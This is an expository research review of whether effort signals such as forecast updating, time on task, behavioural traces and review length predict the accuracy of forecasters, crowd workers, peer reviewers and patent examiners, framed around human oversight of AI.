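The value of updating depends partly on how a tournament scores it. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that errors should count for more as a question nears its end, because more information is then available. Their preferred score is a weighted average of the daily Brier scores:

time-weighted score = Σ(t × Brier score on day t) / Σt

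Here t is the number of days the question has been open. A day without a forecast counts as if the person had given every outcome the same probability, so forecasters no longer gain by waiting for easy information. In the two-forecaster example, the person who never returns still scores 0.16, but the one who updates improves from 0.085 to 0.048, because the second half of the period gets about three quarters of the weight.

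Schuler and colleagues applied several scoring rules to 9,694 Good Judgment Project forecasters and 498 questions, and found no practically meaningful link between how often forecasters updated and how accurate they were. The link varied between the ordinary Brier score and the rules that take account of timing, but it was either very small or not statistically significant. Forecasters who made larger changes had worse scores under every rule, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.28. Training and teamwork were associated with slightly better ordinary Brier scores but had no clear relation to the time-weighted ones. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training sessions and team discussions may delay people's forecasts.

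These results don't simply overturn the correlation of −0.49. Schuler and colleagues analysed scores on individual questions, which depend far more on luck than a person's average over 121 questions, so we should expect weaker associations. They also included many people who forecast only occasionally. Still, their findings make it hard to treat −0.49 as a general measure of the relationship between effort and accuracy, since it describes persistent forecasters scored in one particular way.

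### Past accuracy as a rival to effort

An organisation that wants to know who will judge well can also look at who has judged well before. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected correlations from earlier studies and recalculated many of them for the same 515 forecasters. The table draws on both sets of correlations and omits their signs.

| What researchers measured | Correlation with accuracy | Who was more accurate |
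|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy, on a random half of the questions | 0.75 | People with better past scores |
| Past accuracy, from one season to the next | 0.37 to 0.44 | People with better past rankings |
| Size of updates | 0.45 | People who made smaller changes |
| Number of updates | 0.32 to 0.49 | People who updated more often |
| Deliberation time | 0.30 | People who took longer |
| Length of written rationale | 0.12 to 0.22 | People who wrote more |
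| Questions attempted | 0.07 to 0.25 | People who attempted fewer |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | No difference |

The figure of 0.75 is close to a best case, because both halves of the questions came from the same period. Rankings were much less stable from one season to the next, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44, which are within the range for updating. In a later IARPA contest, the correlation between accuracy on two sets of questions was 0.36 among volunteers and 0.54 among people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

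How often forecasters update adds little to predictions of their accuracy once a good record of their past accuracy is available. Atanasov and colleagues predicted accuracy from past accuracy and updating habits, and the coefficient was 0.173 for past accuracy and 0.037, in absolute value, for updating frequency. Atanasov and Himmelstein used a stricter method that drops any predictor whose contribution is too small. They ran it twice, swapping the two halves of the questions. The method dropped updating frequency in one run and gave it a coefficient of 0.016 in the other.

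The drawback is that new forecasters have no record, which Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) call the cold start problem in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. They found that intelligence and other traits were useful predictors at first, but that past performance overtook them as scored forecasts accumulated. This may not take many forecasts. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, of which people had attempted about 15 on average. The two groups' accuracy still differed by more than half a standard deviation over the remaining questions. Organisations can also use such records to give some people's forecasts more weight.

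Rationale length was a weak predictor of accuracy in two studies, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.22, or about 1 and 5 percent of the variation. Content was often a better predictor. Forecasters who referred to comparable past cases were more accurate (0.18 and 0.32), while those who wrote more about the future were less accurate (0.09 and 0.21). A long rationale can contain either kind of material, so an organisation that counts only words can't tell them apart.

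### Overseers who never see their score

Effort may improve judgment less for people who oversee AI, because they rarely learn whether they were right. Mellers and colleagues attribute part of their forecasters' success to practice with constant feedback. A forecaster who keeps seeing poor scores on economic questions can read more about economics or skip those questions. An evaluator who never hears which AI errors she missed can work just as hard and keep checking the wrong things.

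Updating was the strongest effort signal in the tournament, but it is missing from most oversight work. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes the same gap in a forecasting study that asked for only one forecast on nine of its ten questions, which left almost no updating to measure. Likewise, an evaluator who compares two chatbot answers gives only one verdict. Something closer to updating happens when someone supervises an AI agent over several hours or returns to a report after new evidence appears. In other cases, an organisation can measure effort only by deliberation time and explanation length, which predicted accuracy less well.

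The forecasters were also unusual. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of tests, and the analysis included only those who stayed for two years. Few of them probably clicked at random. The correlations are therefore little evidence of how well an effort signal would identify evaluators who barely try. It might do better at that than at ranking diligent ones.

When an organisation can't score people on the question it cares about, it can sometimes score them on a related one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). It suggests tracking people's accuracy on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to those who do well. The report says it is an open problem whether short-range accuracy carries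 over to more distant questions. Evaluators who judge the value of AI safety experiments could similarly be scored on how well they predict the experiments' results, though skill at predicting results might not imply skill at judging value.

Forecasters can also be scored without ground truth. Atanasov and Himmelstein calculated a proxy score, 2(p − c)², where p is a person's forecast and c is the combined forecast of the crowd. People who stayed closer to the crowd on one half of the questions were more accurate on the other half. The correlation was 0.60, higher than for any effort signal in the study. The method relies on the crowd being more accurate than most of its members. That is usually true in forecasting, but if most evaluators believe an AI system's fluent false claim, the few who noticed the error will get worse proxy scores.

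## Does time on task reveal which crowdsourced labels are right?

Forecasters can think about one question for months, while crowd workers, who are hired online for small paid jobs, often judge several hundred items and spend only seconds on each. Many of these items have known answers, so researchers can set the time workers get and count their errors, whereas the forecasting tournaments never set how long forecasters deliberated.

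### Setting the time

An error-time curve shows how often workers get a task wrong at each time limit. To draw one, a researcher chooses items with known answers and a range of limits, from a fraction of a second to perhaps 20 seconds. Each worker gets items at several limits in random order, and the answer box switches off when the time runs out. At the shortest limits almost everyone fails. The error rate then drops steeply once most people have long enough to finish, so an S-shaped curve fits well:

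error rate at limit t = 1/(1 + e^((t − m)/s))

Here m is the time limit at which half the answers are wrong, and s is larger when the error rate falls more gradually as the limit increases. Suppose m is 4 seconds and s is 0.9 seconds (the figures are invented). The error rate reaches 10 percent at m + 2.2s, so work that is 90 percent accurate takes at least 6 seconds or so. At $12 an hour, 6 seconds of work costs 2 cents, so the curve can also be used to price the task. Guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the researcher first rescales the error rate to count 50 percent wrong as complete failure.

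The area under the curve reduces it to a single number, about 4.0 seconds in this example. If every worker needs some minimum time for each item, succeeding with at least that much and failing with less, the error rate at limit t is the share of cases that need more than t. Adding up those shares over all limits gives the average time needed, so a larger area means a task that takes more time to do well. The number can mislead if people do badly however long they have, because rescaling hides the errors that never go away, and a nearly impossible task can end up with a small area.

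Because the researcher assigns the time limits at random, an error-time curve measures the causal effect of time. But switching off the answer box when time runs out also counts slow typing as an error. Lim, Larson and colleagues avoided this in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2025) by limiting only how long people could look at each image. They recruited 30 people online, trained them to recognise ten dog breeds and tested them on 250 photographs. Each photograph disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the person's randomly assigned group, and a rapid series of other images followed to stop people processing it further. Participants could then take as long as they liked to pick a breed.

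| Photographs | 0.1 seconds | 1 second | 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 | 88.3% right | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Dog small in the frame (16) | 68.8% | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Other subjects besides the dog (29) | 80.0% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Puppies (33) | 82.7% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Dark-coloured dogs (44) | 88.6% | 95.7% | 93.4% |

In the first row, two similar terriers count as one breed. Showing the photograph for 1 second instead of 0.1 seconds raised accuracy by about ten points overall and by 26 points when the dog was small. At 2.5 seconds, accuracy was slightly lower than at 1 second. Lim and colleagues attribute the drop to something like boredom, since people had to wait for the photograph to vanish and four complained that it took too long. With ten people in each group, the drop could also be chance.

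Agreement between workers helped identify the photographs that needed to be shown for longer. When Lim and colleagues drew three workers at random and kept only labels with a two-thirds majority, an average of 161 photographs passed in the 0.1-second group and 212 in the 1-second group. In both groups, more than 99 percent of these labels were right. A requester (the person or company that posts the job) could therefore start with a short time limit and show only the disputed photographs for longer.

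Lim and colleagues reanalysed CIFAR-10H, an older set of more than 500,000 labels from people who sorted small pictures into categories such as frogs and trucks with no time limit. They found that 2,425 workers took longer, on average, over the pictures they got wrong, while only 118 took longer over the ones they got right. Within evaluators, more time therefore went with lower accuracy in this dataset, even though the experiment with dogs shows that the first second improves accuracy considerably.

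### Workers who choose their own pace

Evaluators who spend more time on a task are usually more accurate than those who spend less, at least when the items are hard. In *An experimental characterization of workers' behavior and accuracy in crowdsourced tasks*, Christoforou, Fernández Anta and Sánchez (2021) showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk four pictures of networks made of red and black dots. Two were crowded, with 59 black dots and 55 red ones, and two were sparse, with 28 and 14. One hundred workers said which colour was more common. Another hundred read which colour earlier answers favoured, and either agreed or counted the dots of the other colour. The last hundred counted all the dots. Nobody checked their work, and the pay was high enough for a slow, honest worker.

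Workers who took longer in total got more pictures right. The correlation was 0.23 for naming the colour, 0.50 for agreeing or counting, and 0.39 for counting everything. In the colour task, time was almost unrelated to accuracy on the sparse pictures (correlations of 0.05 and 0.00), because anyone could see the answer at a glance. On the crowded ones, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.19. Time was also a better predictor on harder tasks in the German skills test.

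Very fast workers were mostly guessing. In the agree-or-count task, about 60 percent of those who got only two pictures right finished all four within a minute, compared with about 10 percent of those who got three or four right. One crowded picture had its red dots in the middle, which made red look more common at a glance and led most people to the wrong answer. But some guesses were right. About a quarter of the workers who named all four colours correctly took less than 30 seconds, which is too little time to count anything. In the task of counting every dot, where guessing is hopeless, only six workers got all four pictures right, and they needed roughly five minutes or more.

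Long times were less informative. Christoforou and colleagues grouped the people who counted every dot by how many pictures they got right. The groups' times differed clearly, except among the slowest people in each group. The slowest people apparently did count, but many still got the number wrong. The whole experiment was repeated seven months later with 300 new workers and gave nearly the same results.

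Christoforou and colleagues also tried to use each worker's behaviour on the sparse pictures to predict whether that worker would get the crowded ones right. Accuracy was mostly about 70 percent. For counting every dot, the classifiers needed the worker's answers on the other pictures as well as the time spent. Some of the higher accuracies also mean little, because 90 percent of workers miscounted one of the crowded pictures, so always predicting failure on that picture would have been right 90 percent of the time.

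Time on task can be only weakly related to accuracy in work that needs more judgment. In *Precision Telemedicine through Crowdsourced Machine Learning* (Washington, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020), workers watched short videos of children and answered 13 questions about each child's behaviour. A classifier trained on clinicians' records turned the answers into a probability of autism, and a worker's score was the average probability the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. Workers who took longer tended to score better in Bangladesh (a correlation of 0.33), but the correlations of 0.19 in both Kenya and the Philippines were not statistically significant. The correlation for all three countries combined was 0.36, so time accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in scores, and part of that may reflect differences between the countries.

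These workers had to spend at least two minutes on a video for their ratings to count. The figures therefore describe differences only among people who met this minimum, which may be one reason the figures are small. Washington and colleagues left out times from Mechanical Turk because workers there often inflate them.

All these results predate the chatbots that can now do much of this labelling, and newer evidence is limited and mixed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-suggested labels, some with planted errors. They spent an average of 55 seconds on both the items they got right and those they got wrong, so the time spent on a single item did not help identify mistakes. But people who spent more time in total were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, though they also changed more correct suggestions.

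*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found no relation between the total time crowd workers spent on a survey and how well their labels of texts agreed with other human labels. The test was weak because the sample was modest and total time includes whatever else a worker did with the survey open. The researchers had planned to use the time spent on each text but could not recover it because the survey had shuffled the texts.

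### Speeding up with practice

A worker who gets faster over several weeks may be growing careless or skilled. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed Mechanical Turk workers who helped build a large collection of labelled images. In one job, workers checked whether a question and answer fitted a picture, 50 pairs at a time. Newcomers took 4.5 seconds per check, while experienced workers took less than 3.4. Among the 177 people who completed at least 100 of these batches, accuracy went from 88.1 percent at the start to 89.0 percent at the end.

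Hata and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the majority of three workers. They checked 1,000 of the majority verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.2 percent, so the measure is probably sound. A requester who judged workers by newcomers' times would have suspected experienced workers whose judgments were just as good. The analysis is limited to people who stayed. Workers who got tired or bored could leave at any time, which reviewers with a fixed job usually can't do.

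Steady accuracy can also hide a drop in effort. In the same project, other workers wrote descriptions of images and questions about them. About 7 percent of those writing descriptions and 2 percent of those writing questions began writing sentences that would fit almost any picture, and their work still passed as correct. Across all the long-term workers, the wording of descriptions became only slightly less varied, with the share of unique word pairs falling from 82.4 to 78.4 percent.

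To test whether people were doing just enough to get paid, Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers a standard of 70 or 96 percent on gold questions and showed half of them their current rating. Average accuracy stayed between 93 and 95 percent in all four groups, with no significant effect of the standard. The strict standard changed who did the work far more than how carefully they did it, since people who fell short tended to leave. Of the 267 workers who faced that standard and could see their rating, 200 stopped once they dropped below 96 percent.

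Because of this stability, a short record of scored work predicts a worker's later accuracy well, as it does for forecasters. In the job of writing questions and answers, a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be average. Scoring those early tasks requires a few known answers, but nobody has to time the workers.

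*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found a similar change in speed among three annotators labelling the sentiment of tweets. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Tweets on which all three agreed had taken almost exactly as long as tweets on which they all disagreed, and the paper concludes that speed and quality changed independently. However, as the work went on, all three annotators gave the same label to longer runs of tweets, and confusion between "negative" and "neutral" became more common in the late batches. Agreement on individual tweets may have been too coarse a measure to detect a loss of care.

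### From clicks to a quality estimate

A web page can record more than time. *Instrumenting the Crowd* (Rzeszotarski and Kittur, 2011) proposed using the whole behavioural trace, the log of what a worker does while completing a task. In the paper's example, two people tag a photograph. One types a tag, jumps to the next box and types another. The other types a tag, scrolls back up to the photograph, pauses and then types again. Their logs differ, even though both may submit two plausible tags.

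A script on the task page records every click, key press, scroll, mouse movement and switch to another window, with the time of each. A second program merges each long scroll into one event, so that idle scrolling doesn't look like a lot of work, and adds a marker for every 200 milliseconds of pause. It then reduces the log to a list of numbers, such as total time, time with the page in view, number of clicks and number of different keys used.

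The researcher next scores some of the submissions to provide ground truth, then trains a learning algorithm on those scores and the lists of numbers. Rzeszotarski and Kittur used decision trees, which sort submissions through a series of questions, such as whether the worker clicked more than a certain number of times. The trained tree then estimates the quality of other submissions without using the answers themselves.

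Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, extended the method by adding the order of actions, such as a click followed by a scroll, and the pauses between them. They also replaced the single tree with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. In their study, 106 workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, and expert judgments served as ground truth. Pei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing based on Fine-Grained Behavioral Features*, had 258 workers draw boxes around the people in photographs. They kept a separate trace for each box so that a model could detect differences in care between boxes drawn by the same worker.

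The table compares the models with a rule that ignores the traces and always predicts the more common outcome.

| What the model predicted | Always the common outcome | Model using traces |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone picked out nouns well enough to pass (Rzeszotarski and Kittur) | 63% right | 83% |
| Whether someone tagging images had cheated (Rzeszotarski and Kittur) | 85% | 93% |
| Whether a new worker's relevance judgment was right (Goyal and colleagues) | 65.6% | 68.8% |
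| Whether one box was of high quality (Pei and colleagues) | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| Whether all boxes on an image were of high quality (Pei and colleagues) | 66.3% | 83.4% |

The gain is smallest for relevance judgments, the task closest to overseeing AI. A likely reason is that drawing a careful box requires careful mouse movements, which the trace records directly. Someone who judges a web page reads and thinks, and may give a good or bad answer with the same click. Rzeszotarski and Kittur's experiments found a similarly weak result for reading comprehension, where the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.26, compared with 0.59 for the quality of image tags.

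Some of the early success may have come from identifying individual workers. Only 21 workers produced the 185 submissions in the noun task, so the same people appeared in both the training and test data. Predictions from the traces alone correlated 0.33 with actual accuracy, and adding each worker's identity raised the correlation to 0.89. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested their models on workers who were not in the training data. Their random forest did about as well as before, but a single decision tree like the one from 2011 was right only 60.4 percent of the time, worse than predicting that every answer was correct.

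When workers have a record of past accuracy, behavioural traces add little to it. In Goyal and colleagues' data, a model that used that record but not the traces was right on 69.6 percent of the judgments, and adding the traces raised this to 70.3 percent. Traces are mainly useful for newcomers, who have no record yet.

Combining labels using traces gave more accurate results than combining them using agreement between workers. Goyal and colleagues combined several judgments of the same page by weighting each vote by the estimated chance that it was right and leaving out votes with very low estimates. The combined labels were 72.0 percent accurate, compared with 64.9 percent for a simple majority vote and 66.7 percent for the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each worker's typical errors from patterns of agreement. But there was little data on agreement. Of the 2,294 combinations of page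 and search topic, 1,170 had only one judgment and 656 had two, so a disagreement was often a tie. The 72.0 percent is also the best result from several cut-offs that the researchers tried.

The same estimates can be used to decide when another judgment is worth paying for. Goyal and colleagues simulated a system that asked for more judgments of a page only while its estimated quality was too low. The system used 3,626 judgments instead of 3,984, or 9 percent fewer, and its labels were 67.4 percent accurate, compared with 66.2 percent for a majority vote over all 3,984.

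The correlations reported by Pei and colleagues only partly show how much other signals add to time. Time spent on a box had a correlation of 0.46 with the quality their model predicted for that box. Mouse speed just before the worker finished the box had a correlation of −0.48, so quick movements were about as strongly linked to low predicted quality as a short time was. These correlations are with the model's predictions, not actual quality, and the two signals overlap because moving the mouse slowly takes longer.

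An item's difficulty can also be mistaken for a worker's diligence. A model given only a photograph's size and amount of visual detail predicted the quality of the boxes with 75.8 percent accuracy, slightly better than the 74.0 percent Pei and colleagues got from the best of the earlier trace models. Their own traces of each box gave 83.1 percent without any information about the photograph, so the workers' behaviour did provide additional information.

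### Too fast to be real

Time on task is most informative when a worker answers faster than anyone could read the item. In a second experiment, Pei and colleagues asked 427 workers to label the emotion in each line of a dialogue. They flagged a label as suspicious if the worker had spent less than half a second on the line, had not clicked or pressed a key there, and had never selected any of its answer buttons. They flagged 54.9 percent of the 49,395 labels this way, and still flagged 47.8 percent when they lowered the limit to a tenth of a second. In one dialogue, all 14 lines were labeled "neutral" within a tenth of a second, so software must have filled them in.

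The researchers then inspected 200 flagged and 200 unflagged labels by hand. They judged 93 percent of the flagged labels and 13 percent of the unflagged ones to be suspicious. If those rates hold for the whole set, the rule caught about nine in ten suspicious labels. Some of the mistaken flags fell on efficient workers who used a tool to fill in a default answer and then made changes. The rule also missed some suspicious labels from people who clicked through by hand, for example marking every line of one dialogue as angry and every line of another as joyful. But the researchers looked at the same traces the rule used, and emotions have no firm ground truth, so these percentages reflect how often labels looked suspicious more than how often they were wrong.

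Total time would not have revealed much of the suspicious labeling, because about 35 percent of the dialogues contained both suspicious and normal labels from the same worker. One worker let software mark every line as neutral, spent a reasonable amount of time revising the first three lines, and then submitted the rest unchanged.

Spending a long time on a task is much weaker evidence of good work. Pei and colleagues manually classified a random sample of 85 workers from the box-drawing task. They judged 34 to be competent, regardless of speed. Another 13 worked faster than most and did consistently badly. But 30 took longer than most on every photograph and still drew mostly poor boxes, perhaps because they had misunderstood the instructions or lacked the skill. Removing workers for being too fast would have missed all 30, and a bonus for time spent would have rewarded them.

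What counts as too fast depends on the task. Experienced workers needed less than 3.4 seconds to check a question and answer against a picture, and people could recognise most dogs after seeing them for one second. In a dot-counting task, however, nobody counted all the dots correctly in under a few minutes. An error-time curve from a small pilot can show the minimum time a task takes, but the cut-off also depends on how many good judgments an organisation is willing to discard.

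## Do more hours and longer reports make better expert review?

Peer review is one of the older kinds of work closest to checking a long technical report by an AI system. A journal editor sends a submitted paper to a few researchers in the field, who look for weaknesses and advise whether to publish it. Each reviewer has to understand the whole document, and an error could be anywhere in it. A review may take a whole afternoon, while a crowd worker can label a photograph in seconds.

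### Hours and editors' ratings

*What makes a good reviewer and a good review for a general medical journal?* (Black, van Rooyen and colleagues, 1998) analysed 690 reviews of 420 manuscripts submitted to the BMJ, a British medical journal. Editors and authors rated the reviews, and reviewers reported how long they had spent. Rated quality rose with time spent up to three hours, but not beyond. Reviewers' characteristics, such as age and training, explained only 8 percent of the variation in quality.

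This pattern fits diminishing returns to searching for errors. But reviewers chose their own hours and may have spent longest on the most confusing manuscripts, so it doesn't show that a fourth hour is useless.

Time looked less important in a smaller study, *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews* (Evans, McNutt and Fletcher, 1993). An editor graded the work of 201 reviewers for an American medical journal without knowing who had written each review. Reviewers who spent more time produced better reviews, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for other characteristics. Reviewers who were under 40, came from a top institution, were well known to the editor who chose them, and did not know who had written the manuscript had an 87 percent chance of producing a good review, compared with 7 percent for reviewers with none of these characteristics.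 Younger reviewers also took longer, so age may partly explain the link between time and quality. With only 201 reviewers, though, the study could have missed a modest effect of time.

In *Peering into peer review*, Cabezas del Fierro, Sabaj Meruane and colleagues (2018) analysed 313 reports for three Chilean journals and concluded that good reviews don't have to be long or slow. They defined quality as the share of comments that told the author directly what to change.

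| Share of comments that were direct requests | Reports | Average words | Average days to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 203 | 574 | 33 |
| 25 to 49% | 70 | 631 | 32 |
| 50 to 74% | 26 | 537 | 24 |
| 75% or more | 14 | 407 | 27 |

The best group contained only 14 reports, and lengths varied by hundreds of words within every group, so chance could explain much of the difference. The measure also favours short reports. A report with three direct requests and nothing else would score 100 percent, while one with twenty requests and forty comments explaining them would score 33 percent, even though it might help the author more.

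The Chilean study also provides little evidence about effort, because it measured the days until a report came back, and a manuscript can sit unread for most of that time. Black and colleagues measured both the hours reviewers worked and the time they took to return the review, and found that quality was related only to the hours.

As with forecasters and crowd workers, a reviewer's track record seems more useful than their credentials. Callaham and Waeckerle (1997), in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, examined editors' ratings of 2,220 reviews by 526 people. Differences between reviewers accounted for 41 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for the manuscript and the editor. But when Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared 306 reviewers' backgrounds with ratings of 2,856 of their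 reviews, most variables, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict quality.

### What a rating can miss

All these studies measure review quality by ratings or features of the report, which aren't the same as accuracy. For example, an editor who hasn't noticed a mistake in a manuscript can't give a reviewer a lower rating for missing it.

Ratings of reviews are also noisy and sometimes biased. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 24,000 ratings of reviews written for NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. When two people each ranked the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random ratings. On a seven-point scale, authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews that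 recommended rejecting it. The researchers matched these reviews for length and for the ratings other people gave them, so the gap probably reflects the authors' feelings about the verdict.

Ratings of reviews still give some indication of their accuracy. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a medical journal sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Editors' ratings of the reviews were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws the reviewers reported.

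### Planted errors

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues measured accuracy more directly. They disguised three published papers about randomised trials and added nine major and five minor errors to each. The 609 BMJ reviewers who took part knew the papers were part of a study but not what was wrong with them. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to three groups. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group received no training.

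Across the three papers, reviewers caught an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to figures quoted in *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of scientific publishing. Training helped reviewers for a while.

| | No training | Self-teaching package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors caught in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |
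| Major errors caught in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers caught 39 to 47 percent more major errors than untrained ones. On the third paper, about six months later, the difference was smaller and no longer significant after adjustment for reviewers' initial performance.

Training did not significantly change the time reviewers took. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, gives averages of 117 minutes for trained reviewers and 109 for the control group. Trained reviewers had learned to find more errors in roughly the same time, so measuring time alone would hardly have revealed the improvement. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the second and caught more errors in it, but the papers were different, so this doesn't show that working faster helped.

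Editors' ratings barely reflected the improvement either. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the control group on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 points that Schroter and colleagues had set beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter to editors. Researchers who used only ratings could therefore have concluded that the training achieved almost nothing, even though the self-taught group caught one more major error per paper.

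The counts may understate what reviewers were able to find, because some probably stopped once they had enough reasons to reject the paper. One reviewer in another BMJ test wrote to Times Higher Education that he or she had stopped after listing three fatal flaws and had offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. Stopping early is sensible if the only decision is whether to publish, and three quarters of the untrained reviewers did recommend rejecting the second paper. But it is a poor way to correct a document that people will use. If an evaluator sends an AI-written report back with three corrections, its author may fix those three and leave the other errors.

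Detection rates can also be low for papers that researchers have not sabotaged. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials, though they may have thought some were too minor to mention.

### Long reports and later citations

The length of a review is easier to measure than the time spent on it, which is usually private. In *On The Peer Review Reports*, Maddi and Miotti (2024) compared the length of reviewers' reports with later citations for 57,482 papers whose reports were recorded on Publons, a website where researchers list their reviews. After controlling for the journal's impact factor, discipline, year, funding, international collaboration and open access, they found that papers with a report of at least 947 words received significantly more citations.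 About one report in ten was that long, and the median was 302 words.

In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Maddi calls 947 words a critical threshold and argues that longer reports lead authors to make more revisions, which improve the paper and attract citations. But the number comes from an algorithm that divided the reports into five classes based on the distribution of their lengths, and 947 words is where the fourth class began. Papers in the top two classes did better, but the analysis doesn't show that anything changes at 947 words.

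The causal argument has larger problems. Reviewers may write more about papers that interest them, and such papers would probably attract more citations anyway. Maddi and Miotti acknowledge that long reports might go to papers that were good from the start. The data cover only accepted papers, so they omit long reports that helped editors reject bad papers. Reviewers also choose which reports to record on Publons and may favour their best ones. The researchers reweighted the sample to resemble scientific publishing as a whole, but this can't correct for the reports reviewers left out.

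The database held only one report for about 94 percent of the papers, with no indication of whether it came from the first round of review or a later one. A paper with a short recorded report could have received a much longer one from another reviewer. Maddi and Miotti also did not measure revisions, which are supposed to connect long reports with citations. They suggest comparing early drafts with published versions, which would test whether authors who receive longer reports change their papers more.

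Even if long reports improve papers, this would not show that the reviewers who write them judge more accurately. A reviewer can suggest twenty useful additions and miss the mistake that makes the main result false.

### Adding words without adding content

Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to isolate the effect of length on ratings. They chose ten NeurIPS reviews and made a longer version of each without adding substance. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, turned the form's headings into introductory sentences and wrote out multiple-choice answers in words. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words. Then 458 people each rated one review, in either its original or its padded version. They had all worked as reviewers or meta-reviewers (who oversee other reviewers) on other papers.

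The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73, on a seven-point scale. If we pick one rating of each version at random, the padded review has the higher rating 64 percent of the time, with ties split evenly. Meta-reviewers also rated the padded reviews higher, though by a smaller margin than ordinary reviewers (0.39 points against 0.58). The largest effect was on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, which rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the longer reviews covered nothing new.

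The raters of these reviews were volunteers who had not reviewed the papers themselves, and nothing depended on their ratings. Someone who knew a paper well might be harder to impress with padding. The experiment also doesn't show that long reviews are usually bad, since a reviewer who finds more problems needs more words to describe them. But a reader's impression is a poor check on whether a report's length reflects real work, particularly now that AI systems can write the padding.

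The result also makes the BMJ study harder to interpret. If reviewers who spent up to three hours wrote longer reports, length alone could have raised the reports' ratings. The same bias would affect proposals to reward reviewers according to how readers rate their reviews. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes rewarding reviewers, collecting feedback from authors, and releasing reviews in stages so that authors can't retaliate against harsh ones. Staged release might reduce authors' bias towards favourable verdicts, but it would not by itself stop them preferring longer reviews.

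### What happens when examiners get fewer hours

None of these studies changed how long an expert had for each document. The US Patent Office has, in effect, been doing so for decades. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent by searching earlier patents and publications to see whether it is new and whether it would have been obvious to a specialist. The Office sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application, and cuts that time by 10 to 15 percent at each promotion to a higher pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest, they get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

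*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these promotions to estimate the effect of time. The study covered more than a million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners. It compared each examiner's work at different grades, so lasting differences between examiners could not produce the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received easier cases.

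| Outcome | Average | Change from grade 7 to grade 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +10 to +19 points |
| Obviousness as a share of grounds for rejection | 45% | −5 points |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | 55% | −2 to −5 points |
| US patents also granted in both Europe and Japan | 44% | −7 points |

The ranges depend on how the analysis accounts for years of experience. With about half the time, examiners seem to have searched less, rejected fewer applications as obvious and granted more patents. Rejecting an application as obvious is one of the slowest kinds of rejection because the examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents.

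The last row of the table comes closest to measuring accuracy. It covers inventions whose owners also applied for patents in Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar but the patent offices spend more on each application. When American examiners had less time, the patents they granted were less likely to succeed at both foreign offices. This suggests that the additional patents were weaker than average, but it doesn't prove that they were invalid, because the foreign offices can also be wrong.

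Besides cutting examiners' time, the last two promotions let them sign off some decisions on their own, so they might have become more lenient because fewer people were checking their work. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Frakes and Wasserman also point out that obviousness rejections fell more than other kinds, as one would expect if examiners were short of time. The study can't entirely rule out that supervisors informally relaxed their checks at every promotion.

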